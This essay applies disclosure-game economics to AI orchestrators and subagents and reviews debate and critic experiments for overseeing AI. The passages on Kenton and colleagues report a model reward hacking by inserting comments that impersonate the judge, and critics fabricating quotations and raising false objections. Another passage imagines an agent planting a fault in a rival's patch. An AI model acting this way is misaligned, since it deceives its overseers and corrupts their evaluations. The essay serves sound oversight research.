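Economists study this argument with games in which agents can withhold facts but can't forge them. The classic treatment is *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986). *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarizes the earlier paper's main point, which is that if, whatever the truth is, at least one agent wants it known, then all of it comes out in equilibrium.

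Suppose A and B have each written a patch for the logout bug, and each patch has an even chance of working. Both agents have run a decisive test on both patches. Each agent can show the orchestrator both test logs, one, or neither, but can't alter them. The orchestrator merges whichever patch looks more likely to work, and picks at random if they look equal.

A log showing that subagent A's patch works helps A, and a log showing that the patch fails helps its rival, B. The reverse is true for B's patch. One of them therefore always has a reason to hand over each log, so the orchestrator sees both the favorable and the unfavorable ones. If only A could report, it would show only the logs that help it.

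| Truth | What A shows if it reports alone | Merged on A's report alone | Merged when both report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patches work | Its own success | A's, which works | Either, and it works |
| Only A's works | Both logs | A's, which works | A's, which works |
| Only B's works | Nothing | Coin toss | B's, which works |
| Neither works | B's failure | A's, which fails | Either, and it fails |

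When only A reports, the orchestrator merges A's patch 87.5 percent of the time and a working patch 62.5 percent of the time. When both report, it merges a working patch 75 percent of the time, which is every case where one exists.

A shrewd orchestrator could do equally well with A alone by treating every missing log as a bad result. But it would have to know that A had run the tests, since an agent that never ran them would have no logs to show either. With two opposed agents, the orchestrator doesn't have to infer anything from missing logs.

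### Changing one premise at a time

If the agents could write anything in the logs, each would always report that its own patch works and its rival's fails. The orchestrator would read the same two reports in all four cases and learn nothing, so it would merge a working patch only half the time.

The result also fails when the agents share an interest. Suppose both agents get the same bonus if the orchestrator merges either patch, and the orchestrator would keep the existing code if it knew that both patches failed. When neither patch works, neither agent gains by showing a failure, so the orchestrator merges a bad patch.

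Or suppose A is so persuasive that the orchestrator sides with it in 90 percent of disagreements, whatever the logs contain. The orchestrator then chooses correctly 90 percent of the time when only A's patch works, but 10 percent of the time when only B's does. Overall, it again merges a working patch half the time, as it would by tossing a coin.

Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a less obvious failure, in which the facts are checkable and the rivals are opposed, but each can disclose facts only about itself. In their example, two companies sell competing drugs, and each drug has a 20 percent chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company decides whether to let customers find out how well its own drug would work for them.

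| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 stays silent** | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| **Company 1 discloses** | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

The figures are the shares of all customers who buy from company 1 and company 2. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximize their joint sales, both would disclose how well their own drugs work, so competition makes customers worse informed. But if each company could also disclose how well its rival's drug works, each would want to do so, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

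Isolated subagents are in much the same position as the drug companies, because each can report only on its own patch. Isolation prevents sabotage, but it also prevents A from telling the orchestrator what is wrong with B's patch. Giving each subagent read-only access to its rivals' work would allow this criticism without allowing damage to files.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition never leaves the judge less informed than collusion would, provided each agent can supply by itself any information that all of them could supply together. This guarantee can be weak, because colluding agents may reveal very little. The proof also assumes that information costs the agents nothing, that they report simultaneously, and that none of them can drown out another's report with useless messages. The last assumption could easily fail when the judge is a language model with a limited context window.

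Rivalry can hurt the judge when disclosing checkable facts is costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that each agent may then disclose less because it expects others to disclose more, so adding agents can leave the judge worse off. A subagent that must use tokens to write up a rival's fault might likewise leave that to another subagent.

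### Debate against a single adviser

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using this kind of rivalry to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges. In their method, called debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The proposal relies heavily on the third premise, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

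Early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges in this setting. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting evidence, an example of the first premise, and less of it from better checking.

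Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the early studies assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. That makes consultancy easy for debate to beat, because few people would keep an adviser that was wrong so often.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, made this comparison with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. The advisers and debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single adviser. Debate's advantage was 15 percentage points for judges with mainstream views. For skeptics it was about 5 points, which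 could be due to chance.

The single-adviser average combines two very different results. Judges were right about 84 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37 percent of the time when it argued for the falsehood. If those rates held, an adviser that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would lead judges to the right answer more often than debate did. Debate is therefore most useful when the judge has little reason to trust any one agent, as is often true of an orchestrator reading one subagent's confident report.

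*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment with people, also suggests that rivalry can help the judge. Participants answered questions about obscure scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a session with one adviser. The improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence than the final gap of 9 points between the groups, because the groups had different starting points and the gap could easily be chance with fewer than 100 people in each.

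AI judges benefited less. The table shows the accuracy of judges that the researchers had not instructed to hold any particular belief.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions without a debate, so they had little room to improve. That doesn't explain Gemma's result, which was no better than chance even after it read arguments from a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse with a single adviser, falling from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, so it may have trouble with persuasive text in general.

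Carro and colleagues also found some evidence against the third premise. They told some AI judges to hold a correct belief and others a mistaken one, then had them discuss the question in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for those with the wrong answer. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 percent for the right answer and 27.8 percent for the wrong one. Judges that share a model may share the weaknesses that make a false argument convincing.

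*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports the premise with the finding in its title. If models usually believe what is true, this gives the honest side an edge, but it would also help a model that wrongly believes its own patch works.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a fairer alternative. Their single adviser defended an answer it had produced itself, so it was never forced to argue for something false. In the debates, a critic then read the answer and chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem.

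They scored the judges on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. They also checked how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem instead of just summarizing what the debaters wrote.

| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge verified, one adviser | Judge verified, with critic |
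|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to quote. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily measure both conditions before adding a critic.

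Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. The critic's opening statement produced all of the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal hardly changed the verdicts. On the programming tasks, a second adviser did not help as much as the critic. These results are good evidence for independent criticism but weaker evidence for rivalry, because the critic had no competing answer to promote and was free to agree.

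### Training a model against its critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on math problems, using the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In one version, the model wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In the other, the same model also played an opposing critic, rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solution didn't get.

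Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell from its peak of 72.6 percent. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap. Avoiding the later decline is more valuable than the small gain in peak accuracy, since a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

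The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long criticism, and it won almost every time when it could write as much as it liked. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. The researchers think that critics trained this way will fool the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge by raising spurious objections.

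Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, which made the critic more dishonest. The critic fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, even though the reply was full of capital letters and accusations. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference.

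Competition without criticism failed. The model learned to game the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it scored solutions individually. Rosu and Wang found the opposite when training auditors, so the effect of comparison probably depends on the task and the judge. In the math experiment, at least, the benefit came from having an opponent look for errors.

### Whether rivals gather the evidence

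Rivals can reveal only what they have found out. Competition may also help get them to investigate when a principal can't observe their effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite work by Dewatripont and Tirole showing that two advocates with opposed interests can serve a principal better than one unbiased investigator, because they either gather more information or need less pay.

The most direct test is *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024), in which 400 students guessed whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. Each student could turn over 5 to 15 cards before each guess but only 100 in total, so turning over more cards per guess meant fewer guesses. The score was the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones. Some students earned $1.50 per point. The others competed in groups of five, where the top scorer earned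 $2.50 per point, the bottom scorer $0.50, and the rest $1.50.

Students typically made about 13 guesses. Among those who knew nothing about the other players, competitive pay reduced this by about 1.2 guesses, so they gathered more evidence for each guess, though the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Among those who saw the others' scores, methods or both, competitive pay led to about 1 more guess and less evidence for each (p = 0.01). Under competitive pay, seeing both scores and methods significantly reduced evidence gathering, while seeing only one did not.

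Turning over only five cards gave the highest expected score in this game, so gathering more evidence than that wasn't better. Players also had no judge to inform and no rival's mistake to expose. The study still gives some reason not to show subagents a scoreboard, since agents that see how their rivals are doing might test less before they report. A developer could check this by hiding the scoreboard from half of the groups and counting the tests each subagent runs.

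### What makes criticism informative

Rivalry gives the judge useful information when critics make claims that the judge can check. If a critic says that agent B's patch only makes the test wait longer, the judge can open the patch and look. The Hunger Game Debate gave agents much less to check but still gave them a strong reason to win, and rivalry lowered factuality on its open tasks.

Critics must also be unable to edit the work they criticize. If A can edit C's patch, A can introduce a fault and then report it, and even a careful judge will find the criticism accurate.

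The judge also has to reward the substance of a criticism and penalize false ones. Suppose a critic gains G when the judge accepts its criticism and loses L when the judge rejects it, while staying silent earns nothing. Let t be the chance that the judge accepts a true criticism and f the chance that it accepts a false one. True criticism pays if tG is more than (1 − t)L, and false criticism doesn't pay if fG is less than (1 − f)L. Both conditions hold when:

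f/(1 − f) < L/G < t/(1 − t)

If the judge accepts 80 percent of true criticisms and 30 percent of false ones, the penalty for a rejected criticism has to be at least about 0.43 times the gain from an accepted one to discourage bluffing, but no more than 4 times the gain, or honest critics will stay silent. In the training by Kenton and colleagues, a failed criticism earned the critic no less than conceding did, so the penalty was effectively zero and critics lost nothing by bluffing.

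No penalty works unless t is greater than f. This restates the third premise, that the judge must accept true criticisms more readily than false ones. Whether t exceeds f depends on the judge as well as the critics, and the biases described earlier can raise f. A developer can measure both rates in advance by showing the judge true and false criticisms of patches with known faults. If the judge accepts the false ones about as often as the true ones, adding rivals will give it more to read without improving its choices.
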